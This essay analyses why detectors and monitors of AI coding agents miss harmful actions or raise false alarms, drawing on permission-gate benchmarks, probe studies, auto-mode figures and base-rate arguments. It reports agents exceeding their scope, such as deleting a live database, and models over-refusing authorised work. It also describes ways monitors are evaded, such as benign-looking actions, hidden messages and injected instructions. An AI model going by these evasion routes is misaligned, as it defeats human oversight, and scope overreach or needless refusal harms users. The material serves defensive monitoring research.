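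The bound still holds, because the prefix is in the detector's view and is more common among harmful deletions. The prefix therefore carries information about harm, whether or not the detector represents the reason for the correlation. The usual definition of a misleading cue implies this. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability in the training data, so any such attribute must carry information about the label.

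"Knowledge" therefore has two meanings here. One is information, meaning differences in what the detector receives or has stored that go with differences in harm. This information always limits how well the detector can separate cases. The other meaning is understanding why an action is harmful, and a detector can separate cases better than its understanding would suggest. A toxicologist understands poisons but can't pick the poisoned glass by looking at two identical glasses of clear liquid. At the other extreme, Mahran points out that a program that only copies its input distinguishes every input from every other and is competent at nothing else.

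Lack of understanding becomes a problem when the correlation changes, as it did for the CoinRun agent when the researchers moved the coin. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies the same problem in a model that sorts photographs of birds. In training, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so the labels are consistent with sorting by either the bird or the background.

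Safety classifiers have failed in this way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes, which are simple classifiers, trained here to recognise malicious requests from a language model's internal activations. The probes were over 98% accurate on data like their training data. But a probe on one Llama model scored 99.5% on such data and recognised only 29% of the malicious requests in a different dataset.

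Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of malicious requests while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. One probe classified only 21% of these harmless requests correctly, but 96% after the researchers rephrased them in a different style. The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, which suggests that the original tests required little more than that.

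A cue can fail in two ways. First, the information may disappear from the view. If harmful actions in the 40/60 example stopped carrying the sign, TV would fall to 0, and no rule could separate them from harmless ones, however well the detector was trained. Second, the information may still be in the view while the detector relies on the wrong part of it, which better training can fix. The probes failed in this second way, since anyone reading a question can tell whether it is about bread or a bomb.

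Fayyazi and colleagues' detector is an unusually clear example of the second problem. It is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the agent's activations. It learned to predict unauthorised actions on the matched tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94 just before the action. As far as the researchers could tell, it tracked whether the agent believed the action was unauthorised rather than whether it was, so it works when the agent's belief is correct.

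They then tested the readout on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the files and messages that an agent reads. Agents often took these instructions for the user's wishes, so they believed the resulting actions were authorised. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless actions, the readout caught only 7% of the actions that one agent, gpt-oss, carried out for attackers. The miss and false-alarm rates added up to 1.03, no better than guessing. After the researchers refitted the same kind of readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it caught 89% at the same false-alarm rate, for a sum of 0.21. The activations already contained most of the necessary information, but the old weights had picked out the wrong part.

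An acting system that has a harmful goal can also break a cue on purpose. ARC distinguishes actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that the system chose because they look benign. The second kind defeats any fixed sign that the system can identify and do without. Mahran's results on hidden messages show that a monitor cannot detect a hidden message exactly when the encoding leaves each class of input as frequent as before. By the same reasoning, a harmful action can escape detection without resembling the harmless action it replaces, as long as the overall mix of what the detector observes stays the same.

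### When the answer is in the view but out of reach

If Alex's detector had the ten owners' names and the rule, it would need only ten comparisons. Other verdicts take far more computation. ARC describes a function that is either 0 for every input or 1 for exactly one input, written so that it is computationally hard to tell which. Scripts could have the same structure, with a harmful script that wipes a database if its input matches one hidden value and a harmless script of the same form that never does. The detector receives the script's full text, which determines whether the script is harmful, so TV is 1. But a detector with only a few seconds to run may still flag both kinds equally often.

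The bound needs a small change to cover this. The derivation let φ be any rule. If φ must be a rule the detector can compute before the command runs, the largest value of Σ φ(v)[P(v) − Q(v)] may be much smaller than TV. The error rates must then add up to at least 1 minus that value. Limited computation can therefore set a stricter limit for a particular detector than the one missing information sets for every detector.

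The gap between the two limits can be large even when nobody has deliberately hidden anything. The 2025 survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* describes a network of n people in which each pair is acquainted with a probability of one half, except that someone has added a group who all know one another. An exhaustive search will almost certainly identify the group if it is clearly larger than 2 log₂ n, which is about 40 for a million people, but no method can if it is clearly smaller. For groups just above this threshold, nobody had found a fast method at the time of the survey, or proved that none exists.

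Under this stricter limit, processing a view can help, as decryption does in the example from Xu and colleagues. They also point out that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This can favour the acting system, which may be able to scramble a script in a moment, but the detector would need years to unscramble it. The detector can still block anything it can't read, though this will cause some false alarms.

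Developers usually want a detector that needs much less compute than the system it checks. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Most detectors probably fall short for more ordinary reasons. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that read an acting system's written reasoning and predict whether its output will have some property, such as cheating on a test. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and Y whether the output has that property. They proved that reading the reasoning improves the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2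 I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the reasoning adds about Y beyond what the prompt provides. If the reasoning adds 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

A real monitor can fall short of the best possible one in two ways. It may mispredict the output that the reasoning will lead to, even though the information is present, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may predict the output correctly but misjudge whether it is harmful, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to dominate in current models because these models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. A larger monitor or more thinking time can reduce elicitation error but cannot raise the upper limit set by I(Y; Z | X).

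## Tests that hold the action fixed and change what the detector is told

Yang and colleagues tested the detectors in three coding agents by resubmitting recorded actions with one change to the detector's input. The actions and their correct labels stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the verdicts must have come from that change.

### Three detectors under ordinary requests

The tasks came from AmPermBench, which Ji, Li and colleagues wrote to test Claude Code's auto mode (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Each of its 128 requests asks an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files or code branches. The user's goal is clear, but the request leaves some details open, such as which objects the agent may touch.

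In that first test, auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, partly because it lets an agent edit files inside the project without review, so 37% of all the actions never reached the detector. On the 160 actions that did, the detector had a miss rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 32%. The two rates add up to 102%, about what guessing would give. Anthropic had measured a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions. Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their workload, which used deliberately ambiguous requests.

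Yang and colleagues gave the same 128 tasks to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They recorded each action the agents submitted for approval and the detector's verdict on it.

| Detector | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

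Codex and Qwen Code blocked authorised actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones, while Claude Code blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 24 out-of-scope actions, the test could have missed a modest ability in Claude Code's detector to tell the two classes apart, but probably not a large one. The table also can't be used to rank the products, because each detector judged its own agent's actions.

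Yang and colleagues then checked what information a detector would have needed to recognise each of the 143 out-of-scope actions. For 132 of them, it needed a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. The missing rules limited the task to one owner's objects, one software component or one environment, such as the development system. The agents had been guessing too, and went out of scope in at most 3% of requests when the user named the target, compared with 31% to 75% when the user gave a range of ticket numbers and didn't write "my".

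### Stronger models and more facts

The researchers first resubmitted the recorded actions to a stronger model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24 when Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 5.

Opus 5.5 refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the detector's second stage. Claude Code blocks an action if its detector returns no verdict, so each refusal led to a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. A second stage that had crashed would have blocked the same actions. Anyone who looked only at the miss rate would have wrongly concluded that a better model solved the problem.

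To compare more models, Yang and colleagues tested nine with a common procedure based on Qwen Code's detector. In ten settings, the models judged all 143 out-of-scope actions and a sample of 84 authorised ones. Miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%, so the detector's strictness depended heavily on the model. But even the setting that separated the two classes best missed 29% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of authorised ones.

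The next tests added facts about the targets, first the outputs of earlier tool calls and then the current attributes of each object, such as its owner and status. The pooled miss rate rose from 58% to 62% and then fell to 59%. The facts were of some use in reducing false alarms, which fell from 25% to 16%.

The pooled figures also average over large changes in opposite directions. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. This may be because each model assumed a different rule and applied it to the new facts.

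### Stating the rule

The change that worked was adding one sentence to the request. For a file cleanup task, the sentence might permit deleting only the user's files in the development environment that belonged to a particular component. It didn't list the permitted objects, so the detector still had to work out whether each target qualified.

| What the detector received | Miss rate without the rule | Miss rate with the rule |
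|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus the targets' current attributes | 59% | 1% |

With no extra facts, the rule also reduced false alarms from 25% to 9%. The models blocked more out-of-scope actions and fewer authorised ones, which a change of threshold cannot do. If the sentence about restrictions had only made them more cautious, they would have blocked more actions of both kinds.

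Facts about the targets helped only once the detector had the rule, for the same reason that the owner's name alone would not have been enough to decide Alex's case. Without the rule, the detector can only guess which kind of request is more common.

The rule can also fail to help without the fact, for example when a command identifies a job only by its number. On out-of-scope job cancellations, the miss rate was 55% with the original requests and 60% with the rule added. It fell to 4% when the detectors received both the rule and the tool outputs. The rule alone was enough for most other tasks, perhaps because file and branch names often indicate more about their owners or purpose than job numbers do.

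The three products' own detectors improved in the same way. The starting rates differ from those in the earlier table because the researchers asked for the verdicts again. Claude Code's detector, for instance, missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

| Detector | Miss rate before and after | False-alarm rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
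| Codex | 92% → 20–26% (two runs) | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Finally, Yang and colleagues had the agents restart the tasks with the rule included in the request. Like the detectors, the agents had not been given this rule originally. In the original runs, 91 of the 384 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes. In the 384 runs with the rule, no agent proposed an action that the answer key labelled out of scope.

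### Is an unstated rule a fair test?

The answer key contains limits that the user never mentioned, so it seems unfair to blame the detectors for ignoring them. A user who asks an agent to delete the stale files for a range of tickets, without mentioning owners, has arguably authorised deleting them all. On this view, Codex's 93% miss rate mostly measures how often the answer key differs from the request.

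The objection is right about the headline rates, which are weak evidence of how often these detectors fail in ordinary use. It is weaker against the comparison before and after the rule, because the actions and labels were the same both times. It also depends on treating silence as consent, while Anthropic instructs its detector to do the opposite. By that standard, blocking was the right response to many of these vague requests.

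But the detector would also have blocked permitted actions that followed vague requests. A default for what the user left unsaid determines which error the detector makes, but doesn't help it tell harmful actions from permitted ones. Claude Code's results fit this pattern, with the lowest miss rate of the three and the highest false-alarm rate. A more specific default, such as "only the user's own files unless the user says otherwise", could do better because it is a guess at the missing rule.

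People do leave such limits unstated, sometimes with serious consequences. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system. The instruction didn't restrict the agent to that environment, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

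Their own experiment kept each environment and its correct action fixed and varied only the wording of the instruction, giving 2,208 prompts. In 56% to 68% of the runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. Vague descriptions of the target caused many of these errors. Telling agents that the operation was on a shared or live system barely reduced how often they went ahead.

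Yang and colleagues list a limitation that is a more serious reason to doubt how far the improvement would carry over. They wrote each rule from the answer key, so it was complete and correct. A user who writes a rule will forget cases or get some wrong, and nobody tested the detectors with partial or mistaken rules. The 9% miss rate is therefore closer to what detectors can achieve with perfect rules than to what a company should expect with rules its users write. All the evidence on misses also comes from one benchmark, most configurations ran only once, and no attacker was trying to fool the detectors.

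A separate experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to AmPermBench. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026), whose company is developing a product of this kind, asked 23 models whether synthetic agent actions matched rules such as "permanently deletes data". Each model first received one-sentence definitions, then the same definitions with examples of what each rule did and didn't cover.

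All 23 models caught more hazards with the examples, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them also raised fewer false alarms. One model's false alarms fell from 30.6% of harmless actions to 4.8%. The strongest models did about as well when Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions, so they were probably learning where the boundary lay instead of matching words. But the examples, like the sentences from Yang and colleagues, stated boundaries that the labellers had used and the short definitions had left out.

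### One operation, four sets of permissions

In both of those studies, the starting condition withheld something that the label depended on. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark that always gives the detector the deciding evidence. Each of its 50 scenarios pairs one fully specified operation, including details such as the amount and recipient, with four alternative sets of evidence. The operation is permitted under two of the sets and forbidden under the other two. A refund, for example, may be permitted while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Three people with security experience labelled the 200 cases independently, and all three agreed on 186.

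A detector that treats refunds as generally risky, or generally fine, will get half the cases wrong. Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text by fixed categories of unsafe content, did roughly this. It allowed all 80 lawful operations in the test set and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two of the other seven configurations, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasoned before answering and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, classified all 160 cases correctly. A smaller Qwen model, which answered without reasoning, allowed six forbidden operations and blocked fifteen lawful ones.

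So when the detector is given the evidence, a better model can make a large difference. This also held on a harder set of 1,215 requests, which came with formal access policies from public sources. Policy engines, programs that apply such rules exactly, supplied the labels. The smaller Qwen model approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. The larger one approved only one, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although the policy gave him no such right.

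Adding gpt-oss-safeguard behind the larger Qwen model removed this error. When both detectors had to approve a request, no forbidden request got through, but the pair rejected 171 lawful requests that the Qwen model alone had approved.

AuthorizationPairs also has a close parallel to the refusals of Opus 5.5. In one run, Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model for a structured review listing the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence. All 80 forbidden operations were blocked, but only 22 of them because the model judged them forbidden. The software stopped the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's badly formatted answers. The same fault stopped most of the 80 lawful operations, and only 10 went ahead. When the researchers forced the model to use the right format, 71 lawful operations went ahead and still no forbidden ones did.

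These cases are easier than Alex's in that the detector is given the policy and the evidence directly and makes one decision about one operation. A detector in a long coding session has to find the relevant permission among everything else the user has said.

### Removing the authorisation information altogether

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one piece of information supplied by the software running the agent, and the agent should carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. In some pairs, the difference is what the user has permission to do. In others, the request appears in a document, and the difference is either who wrote the document or what the listed permissions allow. There is no separate detector, so the agent has to make the judgement itself.

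In one condition, the researchers removed all authorisation information, which made the two halves of each pair byte-for-byte identical. They did this to reproduce four existing open-source agent systems, none of which gives the model a verified user identity or a list of permissions. They tested ten models from spring 2026. The table shows the results as percentages of all pairs.

| Information given to the model | Both halves right | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Both halves wrong |
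|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| Source of each document | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 |
| List of permissions | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |

With no information, a model can get both halves right only by answering the same input differently by chance. Such variation should produce the wrong combination about as often as the right one, and the observed rates were 4.7% for the wrong combination and 5.8% for the right one. The models carried out 60% of unauthorised requests and failed to carry out 39% of authorised ones. These two error rates sum to 0.99, in line with the bound for identical views.

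With both kinds of information, the two rates were 14.5% and 37.1%, which add up to 0.52. Labelling the source of each document raised success from 6% to 50% on the pairs where the answer depended on the source, but had no significant effect on the rest. As with the facts about targets in Yang and colleagues' test, true information that looked relevant did not help much when the verdict depended on something else.

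Nearly all the improvement came from refusing unauthorised requests. The models failed on 37% to 39% of authorised requests in every condition. Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data"), regardless of the permissions. In 12%, it claimed that authorisation was missing when nothing in its input indicated this. Some of the rest were artefacts of the test. With full information, a limit of five turns per task caused 15% of the failures.

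### More context for auto mode

Anthropic has applied the same idea to a product in use. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, the company had Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the detector, mainly by giving it more information about the environment.

Some of the additions were facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the detector now receives the repository's current state, which shows what would be lost. When an agent is about to upload code, the detector is told whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Other additions were rules about which kinds of confidential data may go where. The destination and the rule are useful together, much like the owner's name and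 the scope sentence in Yang and colleagues' test.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The detector caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were built to find the detector's weak points. Anthropic added the facts and rules together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It also published no false-alarm rate for the change, so some of the gain could have come from the detector being stricter overall.

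### Errors that remain when the information is there

In Yang and colleagues' test, a perfect detector given the rule and the owners' names would have made no mistakes, but the real detectors still made some. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 38% of authorised actions when given the rule, about the same as the 37% it blocked without it.

Codex's detector rates each action for both authorisation and risk, which makes its errors easier to diagnose. Without the rule, it rated 74 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as authorised. With the rule, it rated only 6 as authorised and gave 76 a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those 76 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. More information would not prevent these 16 errors, because the detector had already given the actions a low authorisation rating. OpenAI could prevent them by having the detector block every action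 with a low authorisation rating, though this would also block any authorised action that it misrates.

With the rule stated, 26 misses remained across the three products, counting only one of the two Codex runs. Six involved facts that appeared only in tool outputs, and in seven the detector let low risk or reversibility outweigh the rule. Three were commands that changed nothing. The cause of the other ten is unknown because the researchers didn't have the detector's full reasoning.

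The strongest current models seem to make mistakes fairly rarely when they have enough evidence. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents business tasks in pairs of simulated companies, with the deciding fact in a record that the agent had to look up. Only 9.3% of the violations by 11 model configurations were wrong decisions made after the agent had gathered enough evidence. In most of the others, the agent opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to.

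The four best configurations, all GPT 6.2 or Gemini 4 models, avoided harm in 97% to 100% of the unauthorised cases in which they had obtained the evidence before acting. Two weaker models from another company did so in only 55% to 60%. These percentages cover only the runs in which a model obtained the evidence first, and those may have been the easier ones.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and Lin added a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but not whether those conditions held. On tasks with protected records, the four models tested handled both versions correctly 31% to 86% of the time without the checklist and 97% to 100% of the time with it. Evidently, the models could apply the rule but had not looked for it before acting.

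An earlier study found a similar gap for general knowledge about risk. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 simulated sessions in which an agent had done something risky, then built three tests from each.

- The knowledge test described the situation and the action in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. One description had a user with a nearly full disk and an agent that "deleted the files without verifying their importance".
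- The identification test asked the same question about the full record of the session, with the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' responses.
- The execution test stopped the record just before the risky action and had the model continue as the agent.

Every model passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. Pass rates ranged from 60% to 88% on the identification test and from 5% to 26% on the execution test. The models classified deleting unchecked files as risky, but often missed that risk in a real sequence of commands, and usually took risky actions themselves.

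The drop between the first two tests matters most for a danger detector, which also has to judge a concrete action in its context. However, part of the detector's job was already done in the short description, because another language model had picked out the missing check from a long record. Every session was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed both tests perfectly. The results therefore show how often models overlooked a risk, but don't measure false alarms.

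Tang and colleagues used this gap to design a remedy. One model rewrote the record as a general description, and another used that description to help judge the proposed action. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised the share of fully safe continuations from 18% to 80%, compared with 55% when the agent only received safety instructions. Rewriting the record adds no information about the case, so any help it gives must come from making existing information easier to use.

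The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones do better. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 more recent models on 1,249 decision points from simulated sessions. When the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm, the frontier models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When the agent had to refuse, ask or find an alternative to avoid harm, they acted unsafely in 27% to 40%. Models that mentioned the risk in their reasoning were more likely to act safely, but some still took the unsafe action.

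Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When they removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect, 52% of the cases that models had handled safely became unsafe. In some of these, the model may have proposed the same action as before without taking the missing review into account.

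## How missing knowledge becomes false alarms or missed harms

When a detector lacks the knowledge to tell certain harmful actions from harmless ones, it gives them the same danger score, so they fall on the same side of any threshold. If the threshold is below that score, the harmless actions become false alarms, and if it is above, the harmful ones are missed, so whoever sets the threshold chooses which error the detector makes.

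As before, half of the users who make requests like Alex's mean only their own files, and 40% of the commands include someone else's files, so 20 of every 100 commands are harmful. The table assumes a calibrated detector, whose score for a command is the true share of harmful commands among those that look the same to it.

| What the detector has | Scores of 100 commands | Threshold at 10% | Threshold at 30% | Threshold at 60% |
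|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and command | 100 score 20% | 80 false alarms | 20 misses | 20 misses |
| The same, plus the user's rule | 50 score 40%, 50 score 0% | 30 false alarms | 30 false alarms | 20 misses |
| The same, plus the owners' names but no rule | 40 score 50%, 60 score 0% | 20 false alarms | 20 false alarms | 20 misses |
| The same, plus both | 20 score 100%, 80 score 0% | No errors | No errors | No errors |

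A detector given only the owners' names cannot separate the 20 harmful commands from the 20 harmless ones in a group of 40. Raising its threshold above 50% replaces 20 false alarms with 20 misses, because it then flags none of the commands instead of all of them. Giving it the rule as well lets it separate the two kinds, which eliminates both errors.

### The curve of hits against false alarms

The hit rate is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, or 1 minus the miss rate. Plotting it against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at 0% on both axes, where the threshold is too high to flag anything, and ends at 100% on both, where the detector flags everything. A detector that flags at random stays on the diagonal between these corners. The AUROC scores in earlier sections are areas under ROC curves.

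For the detector that has the owners' names but no rule, the curve rises in a straight line to a 25% false-alarm rate and a 100% hit rate, then stays flat. The detector reaches the points along the rise by flagging a random part of the mixed group. Flagging half of it, for example, gives a 12.5% false-alarm rate and a 50% hit rate. Stefan Axelsson (2000) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that a developer can reach any point on the line between two operating points by choosing between them at random. If a detector's curve dips below such a line, choosing at random would improve it.

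Changing the threshold moves a detector along its ROC curve, while new information can lift the whole curve towards the top left corner. This happened when Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to requests. For a given view, even the best possible curve can rise above the diagonal by no more than the total variation distance between the distributions of harmful and harmless views.

### Two points from auto mode

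Auto mode's detector has two stages. The quick first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged, using the same prompt with a different final instruction. This saves money because most actions clear the first stage and the second can reuse nearly all the processing of the shared prompt. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full pipeline, which allows a comparison of the two.

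| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the hit rate measured on the real overeager actions, the full pipeline has a 0.4% false-alarm rate and an 83% hit rate, close to the top left corner. The first stage alone has rates of 8.5% and 93.4%. Moving from the full pipeline to the first stage alone raises the hit rate by only about 1.3 percentage points for each extra point of false alarms. The second stage also reasons for longer, so the two setups aren't strictly two thresholds on one score. But both stages receive the same information about the action, so no new fact about the case explains the difference.

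The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% false-alarm rate. It corresponds to about 9 misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate comes from 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, which gives an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The second stage raised the measured miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, a difference of five or six actions. The 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), perhaps because Anthropic averaged several runs.

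Selection bias may be a bigger problem than sample size. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. A detector may well overlook the same harm, so the true miss rate could be above the confidence interval.

A detector's curve also depends on the work it monitors. A later version of the same detector had a curve near the diagonal, little better than chance, on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Yang and colleagues used. Most of Anthropic's own traffic was probably easier to judge because it was ordinary work, much of it plainly harmless.

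### Ten harmful actions in 100,000

Nobody has published a reliable base rate for harmful actions by coding agents. Suppose it is 10 in 100,000. Auto mode's published error rates then give these expected counts.

| | First stage alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | About 9 | About 8 |
| False alarms | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.11%, or 1 in 900 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

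Even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.4%, 98% of the alarms are false. Because the samples are small, the share of real alarms in the full pipeline could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. That share also depends heavily on the assumed base rate, and would rise to half if about 1 action in 200 were harmful.

People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson worked out what it means for intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the system caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Raising that share to two-thirds would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The fraction of intrusions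 caught affects the share far less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching 70% of intrusions instead of all of them would only reduce the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%.

He concluded that an intrusion detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. Several of the systems he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined site, though the best came close to the rate it needed. The same is true of auto mode under the assumed base rate. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 2.0% to 2.4%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 48 times lower.

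Axelsson also describes the fallacy in reverse. When harm is rare, nearly everything a detector allows is harmless, however bad the detector is. In the example, 99.998% of the actions that auto mode allows are harmless. Without any detector the figure would be 99.99%, so a company that advertised 99.998% would mostly be telling customers how rare harm is.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because a large share of their actions are harmful. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, 24 of the 76 actions that Claude Code's detector judged were out of scope. The detector blocked 30 actions and was right about 11, or 37%, even though its error rates were close to those of random guessing. If only 10 of every 100,000 actions were harmful, the same error rates would make about one block in 8,000 correct.

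The number of blocks is also poor evidence that a detector is working. Anthropic's account of making auto mode the default reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the detector is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure, depending on how many actions the detector reviews per session. Someone would have to check a sample of the blocks to learn how many stopped harmful actions.

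False alarms also accumulate when a detector applies many rules to each action. In Beno's tests of policy rules with one-sentence definitions, a model called Jev 1.14 wrongly matched an action to a rule about 2.5% of the time. Any of 23 rules could interrupt an action, and the model interrupted 30.6% of the harmless ones. If its errors had been independent, it would have interrupted about 44%, so they must have clustered on the same actions. A developer who adds rules one at a time, each with a seemingly low false-alarm rate, can end up with a detector that interrupts a large share of ordinary work.

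### A hospital alarm that flooded and missed

A detector with a poor curve can produce many false alarms and still miss most of the harm. One well-studied example is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

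Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this first version in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They studied adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026) reports that the model caught only 33% of patients with sepsis, and that 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

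If the hospital had picked 18% of its patients at random, it would have found about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did only slightly better than chance. Its false-alarm rate was about 17%.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics. Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but said the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The researchers considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to clinicians.

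These results are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it performed better than the first version at every site and every threshold. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

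The Michigan results show that a detector can catch more cases at the same false-alarm rate with little increase in the share of its alarms that are correct. In the 2021 study, the first version caught 33% of sepsis cases with a false-alarm rate of about 17%. In the 2026 study, the second version caught 60% with the same false-alarm rate, yet the share of correct alarms rose only from 12% to 13%. Sepsis was less common in the later study, at 4.1% of encounters, which seems to have cancelled nearly all of the gain, though the comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients and periods.

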